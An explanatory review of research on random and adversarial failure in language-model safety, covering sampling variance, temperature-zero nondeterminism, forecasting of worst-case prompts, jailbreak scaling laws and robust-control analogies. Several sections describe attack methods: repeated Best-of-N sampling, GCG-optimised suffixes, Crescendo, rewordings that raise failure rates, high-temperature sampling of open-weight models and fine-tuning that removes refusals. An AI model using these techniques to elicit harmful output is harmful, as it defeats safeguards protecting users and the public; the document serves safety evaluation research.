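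That share grew with longer reasoning, and question difficulty can't fully explain the increase. Harder questions may both take more reasoning and cause more varied mistakes, so Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median reasoning length for that question. The longer half had a substantially larger variance share, although its accuracy was about the same. Coding agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions than usual on a task. The researchers didn't test a mechanism, but they point out that variance tends to accumulate over a long series of steps unless something corrects it.

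Averaging several answers reduces variance without the gamble of greedy decoding. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each question in GPQA, a difficult science test, and averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the options in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in proportion to the number of answers in the group, while the bias stayed the same. For the model that is right 60% of the time, averaging E answers would give an error of

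0.16 + 0.24 / E

or 0.22 with four answers and about 0.17 with 32. No number of answers would bring it below 0.16.

Greedy decoding would not remove the variance that came from changing the worked examples in the prompts. Averaging answers reduces that variance too, if the answers come from different versions of the prompt.

Refusals can't be averaged in the same sense, but an operator could generate five answers and follow the majority. If each answer has a 10% chance of complying with a request, the majority complies only about 0.9% of the time, but if each has a 60% chance, the majority complies 68% of the time. So a majority vote makes occasional failures rarer and frequent ones more common, much as greedy decoding does. Voting is also of little use once an agent has acted, for example by deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues note that actions in the world are often irreversible, so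 taking several and averaging them is impractical.

### Why identical runs differ at temperature zero

With sampling off, the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in Larsen's tests it often didn't. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave five identical answers to 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Some of the flips at that setting came from the judge rather than from differences in the text, because it occasionally gave identical texts different labels. Such errors account for at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips.

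The likely cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, the result rounds back to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but they add very many numbers to produce each logit.

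These differences are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and". If the model gives "eggs" a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499, a slightly different order of addition could reverse those figures, and greedy decoding would then choose "butter". Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the recipe may change too.

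*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, shows that a language model's answers can vary with sampling off mainly because of how servers group requests. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. A person who sends the same prompt at a busy moment and a quiet one may therefore get different answers, even though no information passes between users. People often attribute the variation to the many processors inside a graphics chip, assuming that whichever finishes first gets its result added first, but this explanation is mostly wrong for language models. When the company repeated the same large multiplication a thousand times on a graphics chip, it got the same result every time.

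The company showed this by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero. The answers came in 80 distinct versions. All thousand were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Further near-ties between tokens must have produced the other versions.

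*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of GPUs can also alter greedy answers. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because a small difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the steps that follow and the final answer.

Numerical nondeterminism is far more limited than sampling noise. In the bath-cleaning example, the logit for "Yes" was 4 below the logit for "No". Sampling picks "Yes" once in 76 answers at temperature 1, but rounding errors are much too small to close that gap. Rounding can still lead to a harmful answer when refusing and complying are almost tied, or when it changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen earlier in the answer and a harmful token then ranks first.

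Engineers can remove the variation by making the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all thousand answers about Feynman were identical. Fixing the order slows the software, however. In a test with a smaller model, a thousand requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first fixed-order version and 42 seconds after an improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models, that builds on this work. A fixed order makes answers independent of server load, but a different chip or software version can still change them.

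### Whether variation is a defect

Thinking Machines Lab treats numerical nondeterminism as a defect that engineers should fix, and rejects the idea that a little more randomness is harmless in a system that is already random. One reason is that a developer who can't repeat a failure will struggle to find its cause. Another is that numerical differences can disrupt reinforcement learning, in which one program generates a model's answers and another uses them to adjust the model. If the two programs round differently, the model being trained isn't quite the model that produced the answers. In one of the company's experiments, training without a correction for this mismatch collapsed partway through. When the company made the two programs agree exactly, training ran smoothly without a correction.

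Joshi and colleagues disagree, arguing that identical outputs are valuable for debugging and audits but shouldn't be the default goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and a single greedy answer hides almost all of it. They would rather have operators keep the distribution stable from run to run and make sure that differently worded answers remain safe and mean much the same thing. Sampling can also improve results on mathematical problems, where taking a vote among several sampled solutions can work better than using one greedy solution.

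Their safety argument concerns prompts whose greedy answer is harmless but whose sampled answers are sometimes harmful. If 1% of sampled answers are harmful, a test that checks only the greedy answer finds no risk, but a user who samples 16 answers has about a 15% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. The table gives their figures for seven models. The last column is the share of the risk from sampling eight answers that a greedy test would miss.

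| Model | Harmful greedy answer | Harm in eight samples | Gap in percentage points | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 70% | 18 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 | 45% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 26 | 58% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 | 89% |

The caption attributes these results to "our simulations", but the surrounding text presents them as measurements on standard collections of harmful requests. They are therefore more useful as an illustration of the argument than as evidence about particular models.

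Even taken at face value, the figures don't support Joshi and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between greedy and sampled risk grows as models become more capable. From Mistral 7B to the DeepSeek model, the gap stays between 25 and 27 points. The share of sampled risk that greedy decoding misses rises because the greedy rate falls from 30% to 3%. Total risk from eight samples also falls, from 55% to 28%, so the models that look safest under greedy decoding are also the safest under sampling.

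Given these numbers, developers should test a model the way people will use it. A greedy test is misleading if the service samples its answers and lets users retry. If the service uses greedy decoding, the hidden 1% never reaches a user who sends exactly that prompt, but a slightly different prompt has its own greedy answer, which may be harmful. Joshi and colleagues add that determinism helps attackers in one respect, because a harmful prompt that has worked once will keep working.

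Much of this dispute comes from conflating sampling noise with numerical nondeterminism. Thinking Machines Lab wants to remove rounding differences, which fixed-order arithmetic can do without setting the temperature to zero. An operator could use fixed-order arithmetic, still sample, and record each seed. Users would get varied answers, and developers could reproduce any of them exactly, including a harmful answer that came from a one-in-a-million draw.

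### Who chooses the decoder

*TempQuant* (2026) describes temperature as "a user-chosen deployment setting". The "user" here is whoever runs or configures the model, who may not be the person typing the prompts. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can fix the temperature, limit the number of attempts and keep everyone else from changing either. If it lets customers choose the temperature, a safety test at one setting is not enough, and the company has to consider the least safe setting it allows.

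The temperature setting also doesn't fully determine how random a model's output is. *TempQuant* is mainly about quantization, which can make a model's probabilities more or less spread out. A quantized model at temperature 0.7 may therefore be more or less random than the original at the same temperature. The paper's method chooses new sampling settings for the quantized model to bring its probabilities closer to those of the original. One version of the method does this at every token.

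With an open-weight model, which anyone can download, whoever runs it picks the decoder. The developer may recommend greedy decoding or a low temperature, but has no means of enforcing it. Someone looking for harmful answers can sample at temperature 1, ask a thousand times and discard the refusals. Chouldechova and colleagues showed how far this can go with Llama 2 7B, which an earlier study had rated among the safest of eight models. With no jailbreak at all, 50 samples at temperature 2 produced at least one answer that the judge flagged for 83% of 160 requests. (Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so the figure overstates the danger.)

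Someone with the weights can also change the model itself. In the experiments by Fraser and colleagues, further training on harmless data made every model substantially more likely to follow unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, versions of the same Llama model trained on the same data followed between 73% and 82% of unsafe instructions at temperature 0.7. That spread reflects chance in both training and sampling. Setting the temperature back to zero would not restore the refusals this training removed.

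## Whether failure rates under sampling predict the worst prompt

If random failures and attacks depend on the same small probabilities, a developer should be able to measure those probabilities by sampling and forecast what an attacker will find. Jones and colleagues proposed a method for doing this. It works fairly well when later prompts are of the same kind as those the developer tested, but an attacker can try other kinds.

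### A straight line through the ten riskiest prompts

Suppose a developer has tested 1,000 prompts and wants to know the highest failure probability among the next 100,000. Counting harmful answers may not help, because there may not be any. Jones and colleagues instead estimate p(x), the failure probability of each prompt, which shows how close a prompt comes to failing even if it hasn't failed yet. They then turn it into a score:

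score = −log(−log p(x))

The score rises with p(x), from about −2.6 when p(x) is one in a million to −1.5 at 1% and 0.4 at 50%. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict record floods, gives some reason to expect that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

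On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts raises the highest expected score by the same amount, and so divides the logarithm of p(x) by a constant. Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a p(x) of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p(x) of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and the forecast rests on the assumption that each further tenfold increase will divide it by 1.5 again.

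| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract harmful information. The evaluation sets contained 100 to 1,000 queries, and the simulated deployments contained 10,000 to 90,000.

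The forecast of the highest p(x) was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Some misses were very large, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, since the forecast and true values differed by less than two percentage points on average.

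In most of these tests, p(x) was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This probability is quick to calculate, but it leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which they sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p(x) would exceed 50%.

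All these results depend on a fixed distribution of queries. The model that wrote the queries received the same instruction for every query on a given topic and never saw the target's answers, so the simulated attackers couldn't learn from a refusal and try something else. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and leave that case to later work.

Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of any answer that their judge counted as harmful, rather than the probability of a fixed sentence. They had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, then used 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but if the rewordings were split at random, nearly every request had versions in both parts, so the predictions were tested on new wordings more than on new requests.

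The same experiment shows how much an attacker could gain by slightly rewording a tested prompt. Llama 3.1 8B had a failure probability of about one in 8 million on a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. One of the 25 rewordings raised that probability to 28%, even though it kept the question's meaning and used no jailbreak technique.

### Two deployments with the same overall risk

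Consider two services that each receive 100,000 different queries and answer each one once. In the first, which has evenly spread risk, every query has a failure probability of one in 100,000. The chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000 ≈ 63%

In the second, one query has a failure probability of 63% and the others never fail, so the chance of at least one harmful answer is again 63%.

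| | Evenly spread risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 63% |
| Failure probability of the worst query | 0.001% | 63% |
| Chance that ten tries with the worst query succeed at least once | 0.01% | 99.995% |

If the risk is concentrated in one query, an attacker who finds it can get a harmful answer almost every time they send it. No such query exists when the risk is spread evenly.

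The two cases also call for different remedies. When the risk is concentrated in one query, the developer can remove it by blocking that query or retraining the model on it. Greedy decoding could make matters worse, turning a 63% chance of failure into a certainty if a single refuse-or-comply token decides the answer. When the risk is evenly spread, blocking any one query achieves almost nothing, but greedy decoding would prevent every failure under the same single-token assumption. An output filter or broader retraining could also help.

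Jones and colleagues found something close to the evenly spread case in their data, where the chance of at least one failure could be high even though no single query was likely to fail. Their method can handle this case but not the concentrated one. Suppose a developer picks 1,000 of the 100,000 queries at random and measures each p(x) perfectly. If the risk is evenly spread, all 1,000 measurements equal the worst case. If it is concentrated in one query, there is a 99% chance that the sample misses that query and every measurement is zero, in which case no method could extrapolate the 63% from the sample.

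### Forecasts that miss a rare kind of prompt

Real collections of prompts can resemble the concentrated case. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the straight-line forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which came from the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

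Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis of the errors can reconcile this with the earlier finding that only 34% of forecasts were too low. With ten scores, chance tends to make the fitted line too steep, which raises the forecast. The true pattern may also curve away from a straight line in either direction. If some rare kind of prompt is much riskier than the rest and is missing from the evaluation set, the forecast will be too low, perhaps by a great deal.

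They designed an experiment to produce that last problem. A small model was instructed to keep a password secret, and almost all the prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates. The other 0.32% ended in text that GCG, the prompt-search program, had optimised against the model. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low, as intended.

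To solve this, they trained the model until its riskiest prompts fell near the line. This cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60 on passwords held out of training, and also made the password much harder to extract. But the new prompts were of the same kinds as those in training, so the experiment can't show whether the model would remain predictable if an attacker invented a new kind.

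### Rare failures without sampling noise

Rare failures don't require sampling noise, as shown by the small greedy models that Wu and Hilton studied, which had one, two or four layers. They asked how often a randomly drawn prompt would make a model choose a particular target token. The prompts were strings of tokens drawn independently from eight distributions, such as English words or fragments of Python code.

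To find the true frequencies, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that plain random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

One family of methods, importance sampling, draws prompts from an altered distribution that favours those likely to produce the target, then corrects for the alteration:

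estimate = average of (ordinary probability of the prompt / altered probability), counting prompts that miss the target as zero

Suppose only one prompt produces the target, and it comes up once in a million draws from the ordinary distribution and once in ten from the altered one. Each time it appears in a draw from the altered distribution, it is weighted by the ratio of those probabilities, 0.00001. In 1,000 such draws it should appear about 100 times, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million, the same as its rate under the ordinary distribution.

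The other family, activation extrapolation, records the model's activations on ordinary prompts, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often activations drawn from that distribution would make the target token rank first. It does not search for a prompt that produces the token. The better version splits each record into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, so that n records yield n² artificial ones. This is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

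Importance sampling did best, and activation extrapolation still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton were still interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find prompts that trigger the failure, which is the same problem an attacker faces. A failure's frequency can be easy to estimate even when a prompt that causes it is practically impossible to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number. We can estimate the chance that a random input produces a chosen hash by treating the output as random, even though nobody can feasibly find such an input.

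Parulekar and Liu confirmed that searching for prompts often fails for the rarest tokens, and importance sampling then gives an estimate of zero. Their own method searches among the model's internal numbers and approaches the rare event in stages. If one in ten of the remaining cases passes each of nine stages, for instance, the event has a probability of one in a billion. This method was often more accurate than the earlier extrapolation method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older method could score better because it tended to overestimate, a bias that a safety auditor might reasonably prefer.

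Researchers have also developed faster ways to estimate p(x) for one fixed prompt, where sampling noise is the only source of variation. Angell and colleagues sample from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then correct for the alteration, and need 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered version to produce the rare event. After accounting for training, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion. They checked their estimates on events with known probabilities, such as the appearance of particular tokens, so the result doesn't yet show that the method works for dangerous behavior.

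They also tried the approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which changes sampled text step by step towards a rare outcome, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses more of its samples to continue partly written answers that seem likely to end in the rare event.

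None of these methods estimates the worst-case failure probability. Some average over a distribution of prompts, and others concern a single prompt the researcher has already chosen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that searches for failures have the opposite gap, since they can show where a model fails without showing how common such failures are.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

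Another way to forecast attacks is to plot the share of requests that have produced a harmful answer against the number of attempts, then extend the curve. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to such curves in their Best-of-N study, but researchers in 2026 disagree about whether a power law is the right shape.

For a single request, the calculation is simple. If each attempt gets a safe answer with probability s, the chance that k independent attempts all do is s^k, which falls exponentially. A set of requests behaves differently because s varies. The easiest requests fail early, so the ones that remain are increasingly resistant, and the average falls more slowly than an exponential. If s is spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the share of requests still unbroken after k attempts is

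1 / (k + 1)

which is roughly a power law. After 100 attempts, about 1% of requests remain unbroken.

Now suppose that an attack makes every request at least somewhat vulnerable, so that s is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The share becomes

0.9^k / (k + 1)

and after 100 attempts only about one request in 4 million remains unbroken.

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute in June, give the general formula for a large number of attempts:

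share unbroken ≈ C · k^(−ν) · e^(−μk)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest value that s can approach, ν depends on how few requests come close to it, and C is a constant. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and only the power law remains. Halder and colleagues found the power law alone when they sent requests to Llama and OLMo models without an attack. When they added attack text from GCG or a similar program, success grew faster and the exponential part appeared. Results for a stronger model, which they call "GPT-Turbo-4.5", roughly followed the power law even under attack.

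In September, Biroli argued that the exponential part probably comes from the test set. A benchmark contains a limited number of requests, and one of them is the hardest to break. After enough attempts, that request accounts for nearly all of the remaining chance that the model stays safe, so the average chance falls exponentially at that request's rate. Any finite benchmark will eventually show this, even if the power law would continue indefinitely with an unlimited supply of requests.

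Biroli checked this with 400 requests and 10,000 random alterations of each. On a small Qwen model, the exponential part began at around 100 attempts, according to one automatic judge. It began earlier in smaller random subsets of the requests and later in larger ones, as the explanation predicts. Biroli also rejects a fixed power law for the earlier part of the curve, because the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts.

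In Biroli's account, the difficulty of requests follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a Beta distribution instead, which leads to a fixed power law. The paper reports 86% less error than a baseline method when using 100 samples to predict success after 1,000 attempts. Biroli's formula did better than the Beta method over a longer range, where data from up to 100 attempts was used to predict the share of requests for which no attempt had succeeded after up to 10,000. Its typical error was about 23% on two Qwen models, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9.

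Biroli is right that an exponential curve on a fixed benchmark doesn't prove that every possible request has some minimum chance of failing. But his experiments used random alterations, and he says his theory doesn't describe programs such as GCG, which use the result of one attempt to choose the next. Halder and colleagues' experiments used attack text from those programs. Repeating the subset test with such text would help settle the disagreement. If the exponential part kept starting later as the set of requests grew, Biroli's explanation would hold for these attacks too. If its starting point settled at a fixed number of attempts, that would support a real minimum chance of failure.

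Mistakes by the judge could also produce an exponential. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.3% of harmless answers, independently each time, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 95% of requests within 1,000 attempts. This is a realistic concern, because when people checked a sample of answers in Biroli's study, they agreed with only 14% of the main judge's flags and 79% of a stricter judge's. The curves may not measure harm accurately, even though his formula predicted them well under both judges.

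Judges can also add sampling noise. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted an attack as successful only if a judge labelled it harmful ten times in a row, and success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the drop disappeared.

### A test with attackers who adapt

Even a perfectly measured curve describes only the attack that produced it. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* compared four types of attack, including some that learn from earlier attempts, and measured success against the computing power each used. Success rose quickly with computing power and then levelled off, and attacks that rewrote prompts in ordinary language were more efficient than those that optimised them mathematically. So a curve can level off because one method has reached its limit, even though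 another would still succeed.

Attack success also depends on the attacker's ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports on more than 500 pairings of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A forecast of attack success based on today's attackers could therefore be too low for next year's attackers.

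Jones and colleagues tested whether their forecasts could help an attacker choose between having an expensive model write a few queries and having a cheap one write many. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. But with either option, the attacker still drew queries from a fixed distribution.

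To test whether sampling can predict the worst case, researchers would have to publish a forecast before attackers try to beat it. For each of many models, they would measure p(x) on ordinary prompts and non-adaptive attacks, then predict the highest p(x) among, say, 100,000 prompts. Separate teams would then get 100,000 tries each on the same harmful requests. They could use skilled people, search programs or strong language models, and read every answer before choosing the next prompt. The researchers would send each team's best prompts several hundred more times and measure p(x) only on the new answers, to exclude lucky draws from the search. People would check the answers that the judge flagged.

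If the forecasts came within a factor of ten for most models and for types of attack not used to make the forecasts, developers would have good reason to use sampled failure rates to estimate what attackers will find. That still wouldn't prove a limit on the worst case, since a better attacker might find a worse prompt. If the forecast failure rate were 1% and the teams repeatedly found prompts that made the model fail half the time, the curves would be useful only for predicting ordinary use and attacks that don't adapt.

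Existing evidence gives some reason to expect the second result. The two protected Llama models that Beyer and colleagues tested had similar failure rates without an attack but different rates under attack. A forecast based only on the unattacked rates would have rated them about equally safe. The test should include pairs of models like these to check whether the method can tell a developer in advance which one will withstand an attack.

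## Where the comparison with noisy control systems fails

The first view compares a sampling model to a robot under random disturbances. Attackers who adapt are a problem for this view too, because random disturbances don't adapt. The comparison also has weaknesses when nobody is attacking, starting with the source of the noise.

### Noise that the operator makes

Cosner and colleagues list imperfect perception, approximate models and unexpected disturbances among the sources of noise in control systems. Engineers can reduce this noise with better sensors, but they cannot turn it off. In a sampled answer, by contrast, the noise comes from a pseudo-random generator that the operator runs. The operator can scale the noise with the temperature, exclude the least likely tokens by truncating the distribution, or stop using the generator.

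Language model operators also know the distribution of their noise exactly, because the model computes every token's probability before one is sampled. Control engineers often don't know the distribution of their disturbances, so Mestres and colleagues give several versions of their safety condition. One version needs only the mean and variance of the change in the safety margin, and others need only a sample of recorded disturbances.

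An operator can replay a language model's sampling noise, but outside a simulation, nobody can repeat the same gust of wind to test a redesigned robot. Chatzi and colleagues replayed the noise by storing the state of the random number generator at each token, which takes about 16 integers in one common software library. After a harmful answer, a developer could change the system's instructions and run the same draws again. With Gumbel noise, the first token to change must be one that the new instructions made less likely relative to its replacement. For example, suppose the model gave token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and drew A. If the new instructions raise A to 0.7, the replay must draw A again. Truncated sampling can break this property, and a harmless replay tests the new instructions on only one set of draws.

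The exit argument remains valid for an operator who samples from the full distribution forever. But the operator chooses to sample that way, whereas the robot's noise is imposed by the physical world. An operator can also check a finished answer and withhold it, but once a robot has stepped off the path, the failure has already happened.

### How low the softmax floor is

For failure to be certain eventually, the chance of failure at each step must stay above some fixed floor. Softmax does provide one, and it is easy to calculate. Let R be the range of the logits (the highest minus the lowest), V the number of tokens in the vocabulary and T the temperature. The least likely token contributes exp(z_min / T) to the top of the softmax formula. The bottom is a sum of V terms, none of them larger than exp(z_max / T), so it is at most V times that. Dividing gives

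probability of any token ≥ exp(−R / T) / V

With a vocabulary of 100,000, a logit range of 30 and a temperature of 1, the probability floor is about 10^−18 per token, or about 10^−180 for a particular ten-token answer. A service that had given a billion answers a second since the Big Bang would have given about 4 × 10^26 by now, so an answer with that probability would almost certainly never have appeared.

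The floor is almost no guide to the actual risk, even when summed over the many harmful answers. This vocabulary allows 10^50 ten-token openings. If every one were harmful, their floors would add up to about 10^−130, while their true probabilities would add up to 1.

Some models cap their logits, which limits R. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report on a family of Google models, describes a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and final logits capped between −30 and 30. R is therefore at most 60, and the floor at temperature 1 is about 3 × 10^−32 per token. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a small model whose developers capped its logits to a range of 23 to make training more stable. Every token in that model is at least about one ten-billionth as likely as the top token. This minimum ratio is about 10^16 times as high as Gemma 2's, but we can't tell from it which model gives more harmful answers.

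The floor on the robot's chance of failure can also be tiny, but it is more informative because it is the actual chance of leaving the path from the safest position. An engineer who knows the width of the path and the strength of the noise can therefore plan for it.

For a language model, researchers have to work out the probability of harmful answers. Nazeri and colleagues wrote a program that explores the tree of possible continuations, favoring branches where the model's internal activity resembles that of harmful answers, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful continuations it finds. Unexplored branches can only add to the total, so the total is a proven lower bound on the true probability. On a question about the ingredients of an explosive, the bound for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from 4 × 10^−34 at temperature 0.4 to 2 × 10^−14 at temperature 1. For Llama 3.2 3B, which was asked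 more bluntly, it rose from 4 × 10^−19 at temperature 0.2 to 4 × 10^−7 at temperature 1.

None of these figures depends on the softmax floor, because the researchers let the models choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step. Every other token had a probability of exactly zero, and harmful answers were still possible. The researchers judged harm using a list of three chemical names, so "harmful" is a rough label. The true probabilities may also be far above these limits. With the same thousand tokens, ordinary sampling showed only that Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was below about 26%.

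Measurement can reveal differences between models to which the positivity argument applies equally. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times to each of five models at temperature 1. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Olmo 3 7B to 17.9%, though errors in judging the answers may have inflated both figures.

### An opponent in place of random noise

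Even a well-measured average leaves room for a rare prompt that fails far more often. Suppose a service fails on one in a million ordinary queries, but an attacker finds a prompt that makes it fail 20% of the time. In 20 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − 0.8^20 = 98.8%

Control theorists handle opponents with a separate approach called robust control. The engineer specifies a set of allowed disturbances, and the controller must keep the machine safe against every sequence from that set, however improbable. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) describes the problem as a game in which a disturbance player moves after the controller and can react to its choice. In *Spectral Koopman-Hopf Formula for Reachability with Adversary* (2026), both players have limits, and the controller must reach its target despite the worst disturbance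 its opponent is allowed.

Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, asked how strong the opponent must be before no controller can keep the machine safe. For example, a robot must stay within 50 centimetres of the centre of a path and can steer up to 10 centimetres sideways at each step. If the opponent can then push it up to 8 centimetres, the robot stays safe indefinitely, because it can steer back to the centre each time and never end a step more than 8 centimetres away. If the opponent can push it 12 centimetres, pushing outward every time moves the robot at least 2 centimetres farther from the centre at each step, and it leaves the path within 21 steps.

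Now suppose the pushes are random, with every size from 12 centimetres left to 12 centimetres right equally likely. Most are too weak to overcome the steering, and long runs of strong pushes in the same direction are rare. Even at a million steps a second, the robot would on average stay on the path for far longer than the age of the universe, whereas an opponent choosing from the same set of pushes could force it off.

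The opponent can sometimes win with a push weaker than the steering. Suppose any deviation from the centre grows by a quarter at each step unless the robot corrects it. The formula from Trodden and colleagues then puts the critical push at 10 / 1.25, or 8 centimetres. Their attacker waits for the right moment, then feeds false data into the control signal. Above the critical size, detecting the attack doesn't help, because no permitted steering command can counter it.

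For a language model, the allowed disturbances correspond to X, the set of allowed prompts, and the robust requirement limits the worst-case failure probability. This comparison fits adversarial inputs better than Gaussian noise does, but it requires a known limit on what the opponent can do.

### What could limit a prompt

Length is the easiest limit to enforce, but it is a poor measure of a prompt's strength, since Bhargava and colleagues sometimes needed only a few tokens to produce a very unlikely output. They suggest measuring a model by the share of target outputs that prompts of at most k tokens can't reach. A safety claim would require every harmful output to be unreachable, and k might then have to be too small for the model to read a document. Wolf and colleagues' theorem also guarantees that a prompt exists which elicits the bad behavior, and making that behavior much rarer lengthens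 this prompt only slightly.

Another option is to limit how far a message may differ from a known one. In *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can change only a few characters of a reference message (five in their main tests) and can read each reply before sending the next message. They define safety over k turns as the lowest probability, over all such attackers, that every turn stays safe. This definition covers both sources of failure, because the attacker chooses the messages and the replies are sampled at random. As with the robots, the guarantee weakens with every step. If each turn has a worst-case probability p of staying safe, the guarantee over k turns is p^k, which is 36% when p is 95% and k is 20.

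Liu and colleagues also claim a slower decline for models with a property they call safety persistence, which requires each turn to have a probability of at least β of being safe and keeping most of the safety margin. Every such turn is safe, so β can't be higher than the true p, and the improvement disappears unless the estimate of p was too low.

The larger problem is that a real attacker can rewrite the whole message. For example, the formal guarantee doesn't cover Crescendo, an attack that steers a conversation towards harm over several turns. In the experiments, six models still stayed safe 19 to 30 percentage points more often than the certified minimum under Crescendo-style attacks. That result is encouraging for those attacks, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to others.

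A limit on attempts reduces the role of luck. If an attacker gets 20 tries, keeping their chance of success below 1% requires that the model fail on the worst prompt at most about 0.05% of the time. The limit doesn't stop a prompt that works on the first try. It also fails if one person can open 20 accounts, and it can't be enforced on people who run the model themselves.

For agents, it is more promising to limit what text from each source is allowed to do. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) models an attacker who can add any instructions at one designated place in a document but can't change the original content. A defense that tries to recognise hostile wording would have to anticipate every variation. Limiting text by its source avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the wording.

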